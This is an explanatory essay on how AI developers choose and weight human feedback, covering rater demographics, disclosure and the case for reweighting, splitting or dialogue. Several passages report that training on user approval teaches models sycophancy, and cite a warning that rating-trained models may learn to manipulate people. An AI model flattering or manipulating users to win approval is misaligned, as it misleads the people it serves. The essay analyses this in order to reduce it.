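OpenAI was unusually open in 2022 about whose preferences its model reflected. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They said the model also reflected the preferences of the researchers themselves, who wrote the contractors' instructions, and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the requests. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone at once.

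The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell from the data which answers they disagreed about. Contractors whose judgements were not used in training preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the same rate as those whose judgements were. This suggests that the model had not simply learned the tastes of a few individuals, but it is weak evidence about the wider public.

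OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to consult more widely. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers for each of 5 to 20 prompts, mostly on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

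On average, participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the rules themselves, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Participants advised on the rules, but the company kept the final decision because the study collected people's preferences on individual prompts. Those preferences do not necessarily account for wider risks, such as whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale.

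The project also avoided the hardest part of choosing a target by focusing on preferences that participants shared. The choice matters most when groups disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that it might eventually offer several. The study included only people who could read English, which excluded many of ChatGPT's users.

Disclosures from 2026 contain much less information about raters. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on August 2. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from users' interactions, from vendors, and from "experienced professionals", who helped represent real office work.

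Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, confirms that the company used preference data in reinforcement learning. Besides users' chats, the summary lists employees' use of unreleased models as a possible source. Those employees are probably much more expert than the average user. Neither company's summary gives the number of raters, their backgrounds or the weight of each source.

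*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. It gave OpenAI's summary a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. A summary with better grades would not necessarily include more about raters, because the EU's form has no question about their backgrounds.

Anthropic confirms that paid workers choose between answers, in a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. But the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gave the company zero for disclosure of its main sources of human-generated data and the instructions it gives them. Anthropic told the centre that the data came from internal teams and outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary.

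Competition is a plausible reason for AI companies to keep vendors' names secret, but a weaker reason not to disclose which population they want the feedback to represent. A company could say that it tries to count each user equally, for example, without revealing how it finds raters or trains its models.

### The argument for reweighting

The best argument for reweighting is that raw feedback already has weights, which nobody chose. In the neighbour example, suppose heavy users are twice as likely as other users to rate an answer. They then supply 67% of the ratings, and only 40% of all ratings favour the supportive answer, which matches none of the six targets. Even a company that wanted to count people by activity would have to correct for how likely they are to rate an answer.

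Reweighting makes the choice explicit, so people inside and outside the company can argue about it. But the corrected figure can seem more authoritative than it is. Lambert lists how many people are needed to represent a population as an open question, and quotas are imperfect proxies for values, according to the study of American adults.

Suppose a company had a sample like Anthropic's June survey, in which 12% of respondents were women, and weighted the women's feedback to make up half the total. Each woman would count about seven times as much as each man. If most of the women in the sample were programmers, the weighting would mainly amplify programmers' preferences.

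### The argument for splitting

A pooled average can hide a conflict. The 45% figure, which counts users by activity, looks like mild disagreement but combines 30% among heavy users with 60% among everyone else. Separate figures also reveal a change earlier. Suppose a company collects 8,000 judgements a month on comparable answers, and 45% favour the supportive one. Newcomers then begin to supply 400 of the 8,000, and 65% of theirs favour it.

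When newcomers supply just 5% of the feedback, the pooled figure rises to 46%, a change small enough to be chance. The newcomers' figure is 20 points above everyone else's, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the company looked at newcomers separately, it could notice the difference long before their feedback changed the model.

A company can split the figures without splitting the model. Ouyang and colleagues consider models that represent different groups, but warn that each could still affect people outside its group. Someone would also have to decide which groups get a model and how a group could opt out. Letting users choose a tone avoids guessing which group they belong to, and OpenAI already offers a choice of personalities. That works well for tone, but it doesn't help the neighbour, and people who enjoy flattery might choose it.

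### The argument for leaving the data alone

The strongest objection to both policies is privacy. To match a population on religion, ethnicity or politics, a company would have to store those traits with people's judgements, and often with conversations about their health or relationships. A leak of these records would be more harmful than a leak of anonymous clicks. Guessing the traits from conversations would avoid a questionnaire, but it would be less accurate and users might not know it was happening.

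People who keep their traits private may also be underrepresented. In the study of American adults, the researchers set no quotas for raters who chose "prefer not to say", so those raters had no guaranteed share of the panel.

Weights also add noise, as the effective sample sizes calculated earlier showed. Splitting feedback by broad group stereotypes people. Demographic traits hardly helped a model predict the ratings of people who weren't in its training data, so a company that gives all older users the answer a typical older person prefers will be wrong about what many of them want.

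These are good reasons not to build detailed demographic profiles of raters, but much weaker reasons to ignore how long someone has used the product or how many ratings they have given. The company already has that information, and it is less sensitive. Leaving the data alone also lets heavy users dominate it.

### Relying less on approval

Reweighting can't remove a bias that every group shares. If 58% of early users and 66% of later users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, any weighted average of the two lies between 58% and 66%. At τ = 0.1, even a 58% preference would teach a model that initially favors neither answer to flatter 96% of the time.

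Lambert argues that biases such as sycophancy come from people, and that companies often don't think to address them in their instructions to raters. He thinks a preference for long or heavily formatted answers is easier to detect and correct during training. Recruiting a more representative group of raters would not fix either bias if most people share it.

Another reason to rely less on approval is that users can approve of false answers, for example when most of them believe a false claim about a medicine. A company can check some answers against reliable sources, run tests on code or ask specialists, all without setting a target for the demographic mix of the people giving feedback.

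After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Ryan Lowe, who co-led the InstructGPT team before leaving OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that reward signals should not come from users. He reasoned that a model that cheats on a math test produces a bad solution, while a model trained to raise user ratings may learn to manipulate people.

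Lowe's caution seems justified for thumbs data used directly as a reward, especially since nobody has published how users' satisfaction affects whether they click a thumb. But removing users' feedback would leave judging responses to company staff, paid raters and AI judges, who have their own biases. Users' approval is also direct evidence about things experts can't easily check, such as whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked for it.

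Companies can instead use feedback to find problems and have someone else judge the answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe an early example in which OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers with additional labelled comparisons to train reward models for GPT-4. GPT-4 made things up less often than GPT-3.5. Users helped locate the errors, but their approval was not the only standard for a good answer. A company could likewise treat a sudden rise in thumbs-up clicks as a reason to investigate.

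### Dialogue instead of more ratings

Cooper and Zafiroglu think that arguments about weighting overlook an earlier problem, which is that the public has little say in what companies build chatbots for or where the chatbots should be used. In their view, adding more raters, or more diverse ones, "misses the core issue", because ratings only let people comment on a model's answers.

They argue that the design of the feedback tools narrows the discussion further. Each person responds alone, can't revise a rating after thinking again and seldom hears back. Of the 152 people in their survey who had written comments to OpenAI, few had done so mainly to raise a social or ethical concern. Improving the product was a much more common motive.

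The researchers want companies to hold ongoing discussions with groups that chatbots are likely to affect, including people who don't use them. They suggest workshops in fields such as education, health care and journalism. A school might object to a chatbot that writes students' essays even if every student gives the essays a thumbs-up. Reweighting the students' ratings would not reveal that objection.

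They are only partly satisfied with companies' experiments in public discussion, such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's project to draft a constitution for Claude with public input. Most of these experiments assume that participants can and should reach a consensus, which also suits the companies running them. Google's STELA project is an exception. It held discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States, but even STELA concentrated on how models should answer.

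Cooper and Zafiroglu admit that their proposal faces serious obstacles. Workshops need long-term funding, conclusions from one region may not apply in another, and developers must turn what participants say into something they can build. These participants are also a selected group, often with more time or stronger opinions than most people.

Dialogue can't replace preference data entirely, because a company still needs a way to choose between millions of pairs of answers. Dialogue is better suited to decisions that ratings can't settle, such as the choice of target population or whether a chatbot should act as a companion for teenagers.

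### Cheap steps and changes to training

Some measures take little work and leave the model unchanged. A company can store a rater's joining date and subscription plan with each judgement and report approval separately for each group. It should keep the categories broad. By December 2026, combining ChatGPT's 50 possible joining months with four plans and 190 countries would create 38,000 groups, some with only a few people in them. Using only joining quarters and plans would create fewer than 70.

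Limiting the number of ratings per user is almost as cheap. Ouyang and colleagues limited InstructGPT's data to 200 prompts per user ID, though that cap applied to requests, not ratings. A cap on ratings looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the target. In the neighbour example, suppose each heavy user leaves 18 ratings a month and everyone else leaves one:

| Ratings counted per user | Heavy users' share of ratings | Ratings favouring the supportive answer |
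|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 40% |
| At most 5 | 36% | 49% |
| At most 4 | 31% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 57% |

Lowering the cap from five ratings to four changes the winner. A company should therefore decide whether to count people or activity before it sets a cap, and it should randomly select which ratings to keep.

Under its privacy policy, Anthropic separates thumbs feedback from user IDs before using it. A cap is compatible with this policy because the company could apply the cap and attach the broad group labels before removing the ID. It could then no longer follow one person's judgements over time, unless it kept a random code for each member of a small panel who had agreed to take part.

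Adding weights to the training penalty, training a reward model for each group or protecting the worst-off group requires much stronger evidence. The company should first know that the groups disagree about the same answers, and that it has enough judgements from the smaller groups. It can then train one version of the model on the raw data and another on the weighted data, and compare their answers. If these are nearly the same, it can avoid the extra complexity.

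If preferences differ between groups, the company has to choose whose preferences the data should represent, and leaving the data unweighted is also a choice. It could publish its decision, for example "we count each adult user once, in every country", so that outsiders could challenge it without any rater's data being exposed.
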